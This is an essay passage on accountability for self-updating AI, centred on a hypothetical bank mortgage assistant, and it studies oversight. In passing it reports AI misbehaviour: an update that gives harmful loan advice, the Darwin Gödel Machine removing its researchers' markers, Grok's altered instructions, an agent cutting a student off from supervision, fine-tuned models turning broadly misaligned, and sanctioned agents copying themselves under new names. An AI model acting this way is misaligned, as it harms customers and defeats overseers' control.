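Defenders of update records accept that a log puts events in order without explaining them. Ojewale and colleagues write that audit trails provide "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation", and that people still have to judge what caused an incident and who is responsible for it. Sceptics think this concession undermines most of the case for records. Accountability involves explaining and justifying what happened, so people who can't explain an update can't give a proper account of it, even if the record names them. Much of this reasoning comes from work on other subjects, including government computer models, financial audits and autonomous weapons, but it fits self-modifying systems rather well.

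### What the bank still can't explain

The bank's log for 15 October is about as complete as such a log can be. The sceptic has to grant that investigators can compare versions 183 and 184 and confirm that the overnight update caused the bad advice. But they don't know which of the 412 examples mattered, or whether the same examples would have been harmless to a version from June that had gone through fewer updates.

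The bank also doesn't know what the assistant learned. It may have learned to recommend whichever loan has the lowest monthly payment. If so, it is probably also steering first-time buyers towards 40-year terms, and the bank should contact them as well. Or it may have learned that self-employed people want flexibility most. Then first-time buyers are safe, but a self-employed customer who asks about fixed rates may be getting poor advice too. Both possibilities fit every entry in the log, but they differ in who was harmed and what needs fixing. A good explanation would let the bank tell which is right, because it would cover what the assistant would have done with a different customer or different training data, while the log covers only what happened.

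The bank can stop the bad advice by restoring version 183. But at one o'clock the next morning, the scheduler will train that version on another day of similar conversations, and nobody can tell from the log whether the fault will return.

Customers will also want to know why. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, use "moral accountability" for the everyday expectation that people answer one another's why-questions. One of their examples is a doctor who can't explain a diagnosis to a patient because she relied on an opaque system. The bank's branch staff are in a similar position. If a customer asks why the bank recommended an interest-only loan to someone whose income varies, they can reply that version 184 was live and that the bank had trained it the night before, but that doesn't explain the recommendation.

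A log also describes a system one step at a time. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, distinguishes traceability (whether people can reconstruct a system's decisions) from comprehensibility (whether anyone still understands the whole system as AI-generated parts accumulate). One interviewee described the risk as a "loss of architectural visibility". The study nevertheless scores traceability and comprehensibility together, on the grounds that both depend on an organisation knowing what its system does and being able to explain it. But a self-modifying system can be traceable without being comprehensible. The bank could document all 184 versions perfectly even if nobody there understood the resulting assistant as a whole.

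### Seeing a system and governing it

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, question the common assumption that seeing a system lets people understand and govern it. They describe ten limitations of transparency, several of which apply to update logs.

Transparency can emphasise seeing a system over understanding it. People learn how a complex system behaves largely by interacting with it, and much less by looking at its parts. An auditor would probably learn more about version 184's advice by spending an afternoon asking it about mortgages than by spending the afternoon reading the log. Disclosures also go out of date. This is less of a problem for an update log than for a one-off document, because the log grows with the system, but the bank may still replace the newest version before anyone has studied its entry. And an organisation can disclose so much that readers miss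 what matters.

The most damaging limitation for the bank is that exposing a problem changes little if nobody with authority acts on it. On 15 October the alarm warned the right people before version 184 went live, but because of the September waiver it no longer blocked the release.

A defender of records can accept all of this, since Bovens also distinguishes open files from a forum that examines them and acts. The two sides disagree more about how likely a capable forum is to exist.

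### Readers who can criticise

Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?* that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience, meaning people with the expertise and willingness to challenge it. They draw on fieldwork on eight cases of model use in government and industry.

The 2050 Calculator is a model of energy use and emissions that the British government made open source so that anyone could inspect it. Its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation, yet they felt that people contested the results less because the model was open. This was an impression, not a measurement, but a hash chain could plausibly gain credibility in the same way, with hardly anyone checking the updates. The chain shows only that nobody has altered the entries since they were recorded. A busy board member who hears that the log is "tamper-evident" may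 well conclude that someone has verified the updates.

Another case is Pensim2, a British government model for simulating pensions. Its reviewers included the US Congressional Budget Office, which was well qualified because it ran a model of the same type. Kemper and Kolkman think this also made it unlikely to question whether that type of model was the right one. Validators who rely on the same drift score as the bank could also share the bank's blind spots. People had built Pensim2 piece by piece over years, and one of its developers admitted to having no idea how colleagues had derived some of its parameters. If its developers understood only parts of it, we can hardly expect the bank's staff to understand weights that nobody wrote.

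These are two examples, and Kemper and Kolkman call for more studies of when transparency works. Critical audiences sometimes exist. The researchers who built the Darwin Gödel Machine read its history closely enough to find the change that had removed their markers. They wanted to know whether the system worked, and they could read the code. A bank's log of weight changes would probably have few such readers.

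### When checking becomes a ritual

Even someone willing to read the record may check the wrong thing. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power examined how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much of the public sector. He observed that auditors often can't assess the work itself, so they assess the organisation's own system for checking it. The audit then certifies that controls exist and that staff have completed the paperwork. This reassures people whether or not the work is good, and when something goes wrong, the usual response is to demand more auditing.

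An auditor who visited the bank on 14 October would have found a valid approval, a waiver within its time limit, evaluation scores above the pass mark and an unbroken hash chain. The weakness was in the choice of test questions. An auditor would need to understand mortgages to judge those questions, but could complete every check on the log without that knowledge.

Power also warned that organisations may reshape their work to suit the audit. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, look for a similar effect in record-keeping for AI. They start from Philip Agre's 1990s argument that organisations have to rearrange work before computers can track it. In a survey of 100 practitioners, they found tensions between what internal and external overseers require, and found that some employees resisted the record-keeping imposed on them. Committee members at the bank might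 adapt by keeping their real doubts out of the log. The survey is evidence that record-keeping affects the people who do it, but it doesn't settle whether the records leave them more or less accountable overall.

### Records that could stop an update

The charge that record-keeping is a ritual would be much weaker if a bad record could block a release. Rashid Azarang's *From Traceability to Justifiability* separates three levels of record. Provenance is where a thing came from. Traceability is how things relate to each other, such as which test belongs to which version. Justifiability is whether the evidence available at the time warranted the change. Only a check on justifiability can end in a refusal, because a log with perfect provenance and traceability can describe a reckless update as accurately as a careful one.

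Azarang began with a real failure, in which an automatic test that could block a software team's releases approved a new version on the basis of fourteen evidence records. In all fourteen, the field that should have identified what the team had tested was empty. None of the team's own checks flagged this. An outside tool found it, and the team fixed the fault within a week.

Azarang sets four conditions for a justifiable release. The table applies them to version 184.

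| Condition | What it requires | Version 184 |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact continuity | The bank released exactly the file that it tested. | Met, if the test and release entries carry the same fingerprint |
| Behavioural continuity | Everything else that shapes behaviour, such as instructions, tools and settings, was also the same. | Met, if the log covers all of it |
| Evidence continuity | The test results came from this version and not from an earlier one. | Met, because the test ran on version 184 at 01:50 |
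| Authority continuity | Someone entitled to do so approved this release, within its scope and in the right order relative to the evidence. | Doubtful, because the approval dates from April |

The committee approved nightly updates six months before version 184 or its test results existed. If a standing approval counts, version 184 passes and the bad advice goes out. If the approval has to come after the evidence, the check refuses every update until a person has looked at it, and the bank no longer has an automatic process. On Azarang's scale of assurance, which runs from 0 to 4, the top level requires an authorisation that refers to the fingerprint of the tested version. An approval given in advance can't do that, so a system that updates itself without a person approving each version can get no higher than level 3. (Most banks would also struggle with the second condition, since none of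 the 47 platforms that Azarang surveyed fingerprints the full configuration by default.)

Azarang makes clear that the authority condition is a formal check, which doesn't cover whether the approver thought about the decision or signed out of habit. The blocking rule that Ojewale and colleagues suggest for high-risk uses has the same limit. It does give the bank power to stop an update whose paperwork is missing or doesn't match, but no power over a harmful update whose paperwork is in order.

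### Tracing an outcome to someone who understood

Philosophers of technology expect more from tracing than a log can provide. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which many governments agreed that humans should stay in control but disagreed about what that meant. Control had to mean more than having a person present, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that a human supervisor may be ineffective when a system works at a speed and scale far beyond human capabilities.

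Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adapting them from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would behave differently if those were different. They illustrate this with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

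The bank's assistant may have been like this all summer. Perhaps it recommended repayment mortgages to people who could afford them, but only because their messages mentioned a salary. Its record of good advice would look the same if it had assessed affordability. To find out, the bank would have to test cases in which the mention of a salary doesn't match what the customer can afford, such as a salaried customer with heavy debts. The log can store the result, but somebody has to think of running the test.

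The other condition is tracing. It must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver is in no state to drive carefully at the moment of the crash but is responsible because they decided earlier to drink before driving.

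The bank's log leads an investigator from a customer to version 184, then to the September waiver, and finally to the head of digital channels. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would want to know what she understood. She may know that people will blame her for a bad release but not know that a drift score can't distinguish better advice from worse. The engineer who built the alarm may know this but assume that the committee has taken responsibility for the risk. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split in an army, where the programmers know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, while the commanders feel responsible but overestimate the weapon. Nobody both understands the weapon and feels responsible for it, so it is outside meaningful human control, even if a log would list everyone involved. For them, tracing should ensure that somebody is able and motivated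 to prevent the harm, not just identify someone to blame afterwards.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account helps the sceptic less than it first appears to, because it requires only that someone be in a position to grasp the system's capabilities and possible effects. An engineer who knows that nightly self-training can change the advice in unpredictable ways may qualify without understanding version 184, much as a drunk driver need not foresee the particular crash to be responsible for it. They also say that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin must accept responsibility for the result. On this reading, the bank's trouble in October was that one person had the knowledge and another had the sense of responsibility. Training and a better-designed committee might fix that without anyone learning to interpret the model's weights.

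### Is the objection only to poor records?

Kroll can reply that the sceptics are attacking bad logs, since *Outlining Traceability* already asks for records that help people understand the system. This answers part of the objection well. The bank could have recorded why the committee thought 200 product questions were enough, and a critic could have attacked that reasoning in April. The reply is weaker for the weights. If nobody knows why 412 examples changed the advice, nobody can record the reason, and defining a good record as one that helps people understand the system doesn't help them find it. *Outlining Traceability* itself identifies gaps between what traceability requires and the tools that engineers have.

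Kroll's stronger reply, in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, is that opacity is a choice. The bank could have kept the weights fixed and let the assistant propose changes to its written instructions, which people can read. Because it chose nightly weight changes instead, it can't use the difficulty of understanding them as an excuse. But Kroll also notes that rapid development cycles weaken the review and approval of ordinary software. When a product and its specification both keep changing, there is no clear point at which to bring people together and confirm that the result is valid. Such a point is even harder to find in a system that changes itself every night. The bank therefore remains answerable for adopting the process, but the sceptic is right that the bank understands little once the process is running.

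### Explanations can mislead too

Even if researchers solved the technical problem and the assistant explained everything it recommended, those explanations could make it harder to hold the right people responsible. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about post-hoc explanations, which a program generates after a decision to make it understandable. We blame people partly for the reasons they acted on, so an AI system that seems to offer reasons can look like a suitable target for blame, and this draws attention away from the company behind it.

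Explanations can also shift blame to the people affected. If the assistant tells a customer that it suggested an interest-only loan because she asked for low payments in winter, she may blame herself, although she had no control over how the assistant used her words. Lima and colleagues warn that companies could exploit both effects to escape responsibility. Their argument is mainly conceptual. The studies they cite find that people blame AI systems for harm, and that they blame an algorithm that makes bail decisions about as much as they blame a human judge. But people do this whether or not the system explains itself, so these findings alone don't establish that explanations add to the blame.

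Lima and colleagues still consider explainable systems necessary, and the sceptic can agree that accountability takes more than explanation. But their argument also points to a use for the log that doesn't depend on understanding the update. An entry such as the September waiver records a human decision that the assistant's fluent explanation might hide.

The sceptic's case is therefore strongest when the tests went well and nobody waived anything, so the log contains no such entry. The committee could still explain its April decision, and might justify it well. But nobody could explain the update itself or give good grounds for thinking the next one would be safer. The regulator would have to decide whether the committee should answer for the update anyway.

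## Who is responsible for what the system does after release

Suppose the alarm had stayed silent on 15 October, the assistant had passed every test and nobody had signed a waiver. Version 184 would still have given customers the same bad advice. Nobody would deserve blame for that advice, according to Matthias's argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The article introduced the idea of a responsibility gap for machines that learn, and much of the later work builds on it or tries to refute it.

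### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. The manufacturer tells the operator what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it on those terms takes over responsibility for the results. People who burn down their house with an ordinary candle are responsible themselves, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is. A technician who steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, has done nothing wrong, and society bears the loss. Matthias expects machines that learn in use to make such cases common, for these reasons:

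1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules after it leaves the factory, in response to people and situations that its maker can't predict.
3. Such a machine is bound to make mistakes, because it learns by trying things out.
4. Often nobody can supervise it. It may work too fast, or have more information than its operator, or be there precisely because no expert is available.
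5. So neither the maker nor the operator knows or controls enough to be responsible for everything it does.
6. Society won't give these machines up, because simpler programs can't handle tasks such as traffic control or planetary exploration.

Matthias gives the example of a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall in the long run, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. Matthias concludes that blaming the manufacturer would be unjust.

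Whether a maker is responsible for a failure depends largely on how specific its knowledge must be. Matthias accepts that a maker may know how often its machines fail, but doesn't think that is enough to determine who is responsible for a particular failure. Yet we hold people responsible based on statistics in other settings. A brewery that knows one bottle in a thousand will explode can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which one.

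### What a perfect record would change

Even if the bank's log is complete, accurate and impossible to alter, each entry comes too late for anyone to know about the update in advance, so under the first premise the bank's staff still have an excuse for that update. But the log also covers the 183 versions before it. If a dozen earlier updates had shifted the assistant's advice in ways that nobody intended, the bank could hardly claim in October that another unintended shift was unforeseeable. Ignorance becomes a weaker excuse as the history gets longer, at least for kinds of failure that have happened before.

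The second premise is about control, and a log doesn't enable anyone to stop anything. But it can help to separate the maker's responsibility from the operator's again, as the instruction manual used to. If the fingerprint of the supplier's original model is the same in October as it was in April, the change came from the weights that the bank added.

Matthias's third premise fits the bank's assistant less well than it fits the lift. The lift learns by experimenting on its passengers, whereas the assistant learns at night and the bank tests the result before any customer sees it, so its mistakes don't have to reach the public. The bank also saves every version, so an auditor can test version 184 for as long as it takes, even after the bank has replaced it. This counters Matthias's other argument, that nobody can fully check a system that never stops changing.

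The premises about supervision and necessity have little to do with records, and they are weak in this case. Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no pathologist, where it makes no sense to insist that one check the results. The bank, however, employs mortgage advisers who could check the assistant's work. It could also update the assistant monthly, or not at all, and still sell mortgages.

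If the record is perfect, Matthias can therefore conclude only that nobody may deserve blame for this particular change in the assistant's advice. Someone may still deserve blame for putting the assistant into service. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate point and suggests that there may have been no safer system to sell. When a bank has safer alternatives, the case for blaming it rests mostly on its decision to use the assistant.

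### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias's position "fatalism", because it presents the gap as new and impossible to close. They point out that long before computers could learn, large organisations caused harms for which no individual was to blame. They also reject the opposite view, "deflationism", whose defenders compare AI to bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse without anyone being at fault, and society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people are still trying to work out what it means for AI. They argue that there are four gaps with different causes, and a record doesn't affect them all equally.

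The culpability gap, which Matthias described, arises when people have a legitimate excuse for a harm. It has two main sources. Sometimes so many people and companies contribute to a system that nobody can tell who did what, and a good record deals with this directly. In other cases, nobody could have predicted the outcome. A record may then even widen the gap, because staff who followed every procedure can use it to prove their excuse. That is fair if they really took care, but it means better records won't always give the public somebody to blame.

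The moral accountability gap leaves the bank's branch staff unable to tell a customer why the assistant recommended a particular loan. The log doesn't close this gap, though it helps explain people's decisions, such as why the committee chose nightly updates. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that engineers need to be able to discuss a system's purpose with one another while they build it. Written reasons for each approval would give the bank's engineers something to discuss.

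Public accountability is the duty of public bodies to explain their decisions to a public forum. If a city's housing office used a similar assistant to advise tenants, much of its caseworkers' discretion would pass to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies, whose work the public rarely sees. A record could narrow this gap more than any other, because it would make those workers' choices visible. But the office would need a contract that gives it access to the record. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite American welfare systems whose private contractors could not or would not explain why their software had failed.

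Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm. Some people don't realise they have this duty, and having to sign an entry might make them aware of it. Signing would do less for people who know about the duty but lack the skill or the will to act on it. In the original version of the bank case, for example, the head of digital channels knew that the alarm existed to protect customers, but she signed a waiver anyway because releases were running late.

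### Responsibility without foresight

A third group of writers thinks that the debate should not start with foresight. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that if a responsibility gap ever appears, it will be because people chose to allow one. Johnson distinguishes deciding to use a machine that nobody fully understands or controls from accepting that nobody will answer for what it does. Matthias treats these as one decision, but societies have often made the first without the second. Under strict liability, for instance, companies pay for some harms that they could not have prevented.

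Johnson, writing about future systems, also denies that technology develops along a fixed path towards machines beyond human control. Funders, regulators, manufacturers and customers all influence what gets built. This is easier to see now that companies are making such choices. Cursor's staff decided to retrain their coding model several times a day, and the bank's committee decided to approve updates that no person would check.

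This shows that we can assign responsibility without foresight, but not that doing so is fair. A society could also decide to hold the bank's receptionist responsible, and that would be unfair. Johnson's main reason for keeping humans responsible is practical. It keeps developers under pressure to make their systems safe. That is a good reason for a rule, but it may not be enough to justify firing an engineer over an unforeseeable update.

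*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) is about AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the "principal" who puts an agent to work. In the paper's example, a research leader's agent handles her correspondence, dealing with dozens of items an hour. It keeps declining meetings that it treats as low priority, and this cuts one student off from supervision. The research leader didn't foresee this and couldn't have checked every message. Baum and colleagues hold that she must still answer to the student, and they call this strict moral answerability. "Strict" means, as in law, that it doesn't depend on fault.

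They derive her responsibility from her role. A group leader has a duty to look after her students, and she kept that duty when she handed her calendar to an agent. She could fulfil it by giving the agent suitable rules, checking what it did and revising the rules. If a student suffers anyway, she owes that student an account. She might justify what happened, or admit that the rules were inadequate but offer an excuse, or apologise. The question of blame arises only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

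The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to accounts of this kind. He holds that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and nobody has that opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues answer that there are two kinds of opportunity. The research leader had no chance to stop the particular message that did the damage, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm. Likewise, the members of the bank's committee could not have foreseen version 184 in April, but they knew that a mortgage assistant might recommend unsuitable loans and could have guarded against that.

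On this account, the customer has a right to an answer because of the bank's role and its earlier chance to take precautions, so that right remains even when the bank can't fully explain the system's behavior in technical terms. The bank would owe the answer even if it had kept no log, but a log helps it give the answer and helps others judge whether the answer is good.

Baum and colleagues allow that several parties can each be fully answerable for the same harm. If the research leader's rules were sensible but the agent's software failed to follow them, the company that supplied the software must answer too, and her share doesn't shrink. They also think a principal has a duty not to deploy a system until it can be overseen properly. Their account depends on the agent continuing to follow the rules its principal sets, so a bank that can't tell whether its agent's update last night preserved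 those rules has, on their view, a reason to stop the updates.

### Does this blame people for what they couldn't prevent?

Baum and colleagues distinguish being answerable from being blameworthy, in reply to the objection that strict answerability punishes bad luck. Two banks might make the same careful decision in April, and only one might get a version 184. That bank has to explain itself, but if its precautions were good, the explanation will clear it of blame.

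This works well as philosophy but is harder to maintain inside an organisation. An employee who has to explain a scandal to the regulator may lose a promotion however good the explanation is. Accountability in Bovens's sense also includes possible consequences, and once a forum can impose them, the question of fairness returns. The complaint has much more force when the consequences fall on individuals than on the company. The company chose the nightly updates, profited from them and can insure itself against losses. An individual may only have signed a form, perhaps without the knowledge or time to assess what it covered. A reasonable compromise is to make the company answer and pay regardless of fault, and to penalise individuals only for what they knew or should have known.

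### Could the AI system bear the obligations?

A minority of writers would give some obligations to the AI system itself. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares AI agents to ships. The owner of a ship that causes damage can hide behind foreign shell companies, so maritime law lets a court seize the ship and sell it to pay the victims, without anyone having to believe that the ship is conscious. A court could similarly seize an agent's funds or revoke its licence to operate. Leibo and colleagues are thinking mainly of agents with no identifiable owner, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies.

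The bank's assistant has an owner that is easy to find and has plenty of money, so the proposal would add little, and it might do harm. Leibo and colleagues mention the Roman *peculium*, a fund that slave owners set aside for a slave's business dealings, which capped the owner's liability. A bank might want to cap its own liability in the same way, at whatever it had put into the assistant's account. Leibo and colleagues also note that an agent under sanction might copy itself and return under a new name, and they suggest registering agents with fingerprints of their code. But if an agent rewrites itself every night, its code will stop matching the registered fingerprint, and the registrar would need a record of its updates to identify it.

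### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has already written a version of the third position into law. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even if they were not careless, and counts software as a product. It applies to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.) The previous directive, from 1985, still covers anything already in service by then.

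The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so customers with unaffordable mortgages couldn't use it, though they might have claims under contract law or national rules. The bank is therefore only an analogy here, but several of the directive's provisions closely fit self-modifying systems.

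- **Continued learning.** A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In deciding this, courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Learning is therefore part of what the court judges, and not an excuse.
- **Control after sale.** Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. They lose this defence if the defect came from a software update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, while the product was still under their control. A manufacturer has control if it supplies or authorises updates, or merely has the ability to supply them.
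- **Disclosure.** If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present it in a form that is easy to understand.
- **Presumptions.** The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence. It must also presume a defect, or the link between defect and harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

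If Matthias's lift had injured someone, its manufacturer could not escape liability under these rules by arguing that the lift was safe when it left the factory, provided that the manufacturer still controlled the software. Its only defence based on ignorance would be that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This test is objective, so the manufacturer's own failure to notice the defect isn't enough. Anyone could have found the fault in version 184 by asking it about a self-employed customer. Member states may remove this defence, within limits.

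The presumptions matter most for the sceptics' complaint that nobody can explain an update. The European Union has partly decided who loses when there is no explanation, though it has not solved the problem itself. A claimant who shows that a defect is likely doesn't have to work out what 412 training examples did to the weights, and the manufacturer has to find evidence to the contrary. A detailed log would be some of the best evidence available to either side. But the disclosure rule covers only evidence that the manufacturer has, and the directive doesn't itself require anyone to keep an update log. A company might hope to do better without one, but that would be risky because it would also have less evidence to rebut a presumption.

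EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, but not all of them will meet the deadline. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. There is also a dispute about what the directive leaves out. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over AI harms on grounds of fault. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the case for a new attempt. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that centrist parties in the European Parliament were split in October over reviving such rules.

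### Approving a range of changes in advance

Liability law mostly deals with harm that has already happened, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve planned changes to medical devices in advance. Normally, a company that significantly alters an approved device has to apply again, which is impractical for software that improves every few months. A change in the law in December 2022 gave the FDA explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

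A plan has three parts. The company describes the changes it intends to make. It explains how it will collect data, retrain the program, and test and release each new version, including the results that version must achieve. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and how it will control those risks. For example, the maker of a program that detects bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it for new types of scanner, and promise to release a new version only if it misses no more cases than the old one. The company can then make those changes without a new application, but it has to apply to the FDA again if it wants the program to detect tumours as well.

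Nguyen and colleagues observe that certifying a self-evolving robot means certifying a process that can produce new behaviour, and that robot safety standards offer no clear way to do this. The FDA's plans are a working example of how to do it in another field. They also make update records useful, because an inspector can compare each logged change with what the plan allowed.

The bank's April approval, with its single condition about alarms, was a very loose plan of this kind. An FDA-style plan might have allowed the assistant to learn about new products but not to change how it judges affordability, and it would have required a test to distinguish the two. A version that failed the test would have been outside the plan. The head of digital channels also could not have waived the alarm on her own, because the regulator would have approved it as part of the plan.

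However, the bank probably could not get such a plan approved. The FDA expects a limited number of specific changes that the company can test, and "whatever the assistant learns from tonight's conversations" is not specific. The bank would have to restrict what the assistant could learn or accept that some updates must wait for a person. Both options have real drawbacks, but having to choose between them makes clear which decision the bank should answer for.

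### Dividing responsibility in the bank's case

The mortgage case involves four parties: the company that supplied the underlying model, the bank, the people who approved the updates and the customer. The table is drawn up as if the directive covered the customers' losses and the April approval were an FDA-style plan.

| Party | Under rules like the EU directive | Under a plan like the FDA's |
|---|---|---|
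| Model supplier | Liable if its model was defective and made the assistant defective. Not liable if the fault lay in the bank's design or instructions. | Tells the bank what it knows about how further training affects the model. |
| Bank | Liable as manufacturer, because it offers the assistant under its own name and controls the updates. | Keeps every update within the plan and stops those that fail a test. |
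| Approvers | Not personally liable simply for having signed. The bank pays. | Answer for the limits they set, the tests they chose and any exception they granted. |
| Customer | Can claim despite any exclusion in the contract, though a court may reduce the award if the customer was also at fault. | Should know that the assistant changes over time. |

If both the supplier and the bank were liable, the customer could claim the full amount from either, without knowing whether the fault lay in the original model or in the added weights. The two companies would need to know that to settle their shares afterwards, so the log would be especially useful to them then.

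Without such rules, the customer may bear the loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the client, and notes that the directive won't change this because it doesn't cover lost money.

Companies can also divide responsibility internally before anything goes wrong. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a code for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers who follow it must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. They must also give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power. The bank could adapt this by making the head of digital channels the owner of the risk and putting a separate monitoring team in charge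 of the alarm, so that she could no longer switch off a safeguard that was delaying her own releases.

### The unauthorised change to Grok

A case from May 2025 shows how much a company may learn by tracing a change. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on the social network X. On 14 May it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated subjects. The next day, xAI said on X that someone had changed Grok's prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every question, without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The new instructions required Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company said that the change broke its internal policies and that whoever made it had bypassed the usual review of prompt changes.

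xAI identified the change, when it was made and the control that had failed. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and did so. It also promised to stop employees from changing the prompts without review and to set up a team to monitor answers around the clock. But in its statement, posted from the company's account, xAI didn't name the person responsible, explain their motive or announce any penalty. The public could ask about these things but couldn't compel an answer. In July, despite the new measures, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and traced the problem to another change, which had been live for about 16 hours.

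The May incident was unusually easy to explain because the change was to Grok's written instructions, not to the model's weights. Investigators could read the new instruction and see why Grok kept returning to the same subject. After a weight update, xAI might have been able to give the same timestamp and make the same promises, but investigators would have had no such instruction to read.

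## Whether knowing the training data reveals what an update did

The bank's log identifies all 412 examples that went into version 184, and an employee could read them in an afternoon. All three positions depend to some extent on the factual question of whether that employee would learn anything about the assistant's advice. If the data show what an update will do, a bank that releases a bad one has little excuse, but if they don't, the bank may have a complete record of the examples and still not know what the update did.

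A reader might hope to use the training data to predict what an update will do, or to diagnose a problem afterwards. Predicting how version 184 will behave means working it out from the 412 examples at five past one, before training starts. Diagnosis begins the following afternoon, when an investigator searches the data for the cause of the interest-only loans that the loan officer has reported. Diagnosis is easier because the investigator knows which behaviour to explain and can test a suspicion by retraining the model without the suspect examples. Successful diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have predicted the problem.

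### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of insecure computer code, and the models began to misbehave on subjects that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" describes behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intended. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from a more familiar problem, in which fine-tuning makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) notes that Betley and others later trained a model on outdated names for birds, and it began to answer as if it were the nineteenth century.

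Both experiments suggest that it is hard to predict an update's effects from its training data. A reviewer who read the insecure code would expect the model to write insecure code, and would test for that. Similarly, suppose one night's examples at the bank left out the usual warning about early repayment charges. A careful reviewer would check what the assistant now tells customers about early repayment, but might not think to check whether it had become less honest about everything else.

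The effect doesn't always occur. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only two of the 12 open models tested became misaligned consistently, and that the problem was concentrated in models with more than 200 billion weights. The models learned their intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping the training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the improvement on the task. Where the researchers couldn't stop early, a lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of the misalignment. The same file of examples can be harmless or harmful depending on how long the bank trains on it and at what learning rate, so a record that lists the data without the training settings leaves out part of the cause.

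Small features of the data matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misalignment that appeared or disappeared depending on seemingly minor properties of the training examples. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, on Betley's insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Before fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe responses to 40.75% of attack prompts. Insecure code raised the figure to 45.40%, and secure code raised it to 47.85%. The test measured resistance to attack, so it doesn't refute Betley's finding about broader misbehaviour, and the gap between the two fine-tuned models is small. Still, anyone who ranked the two files by reading them would have expected the insecure code to raise the figure more.

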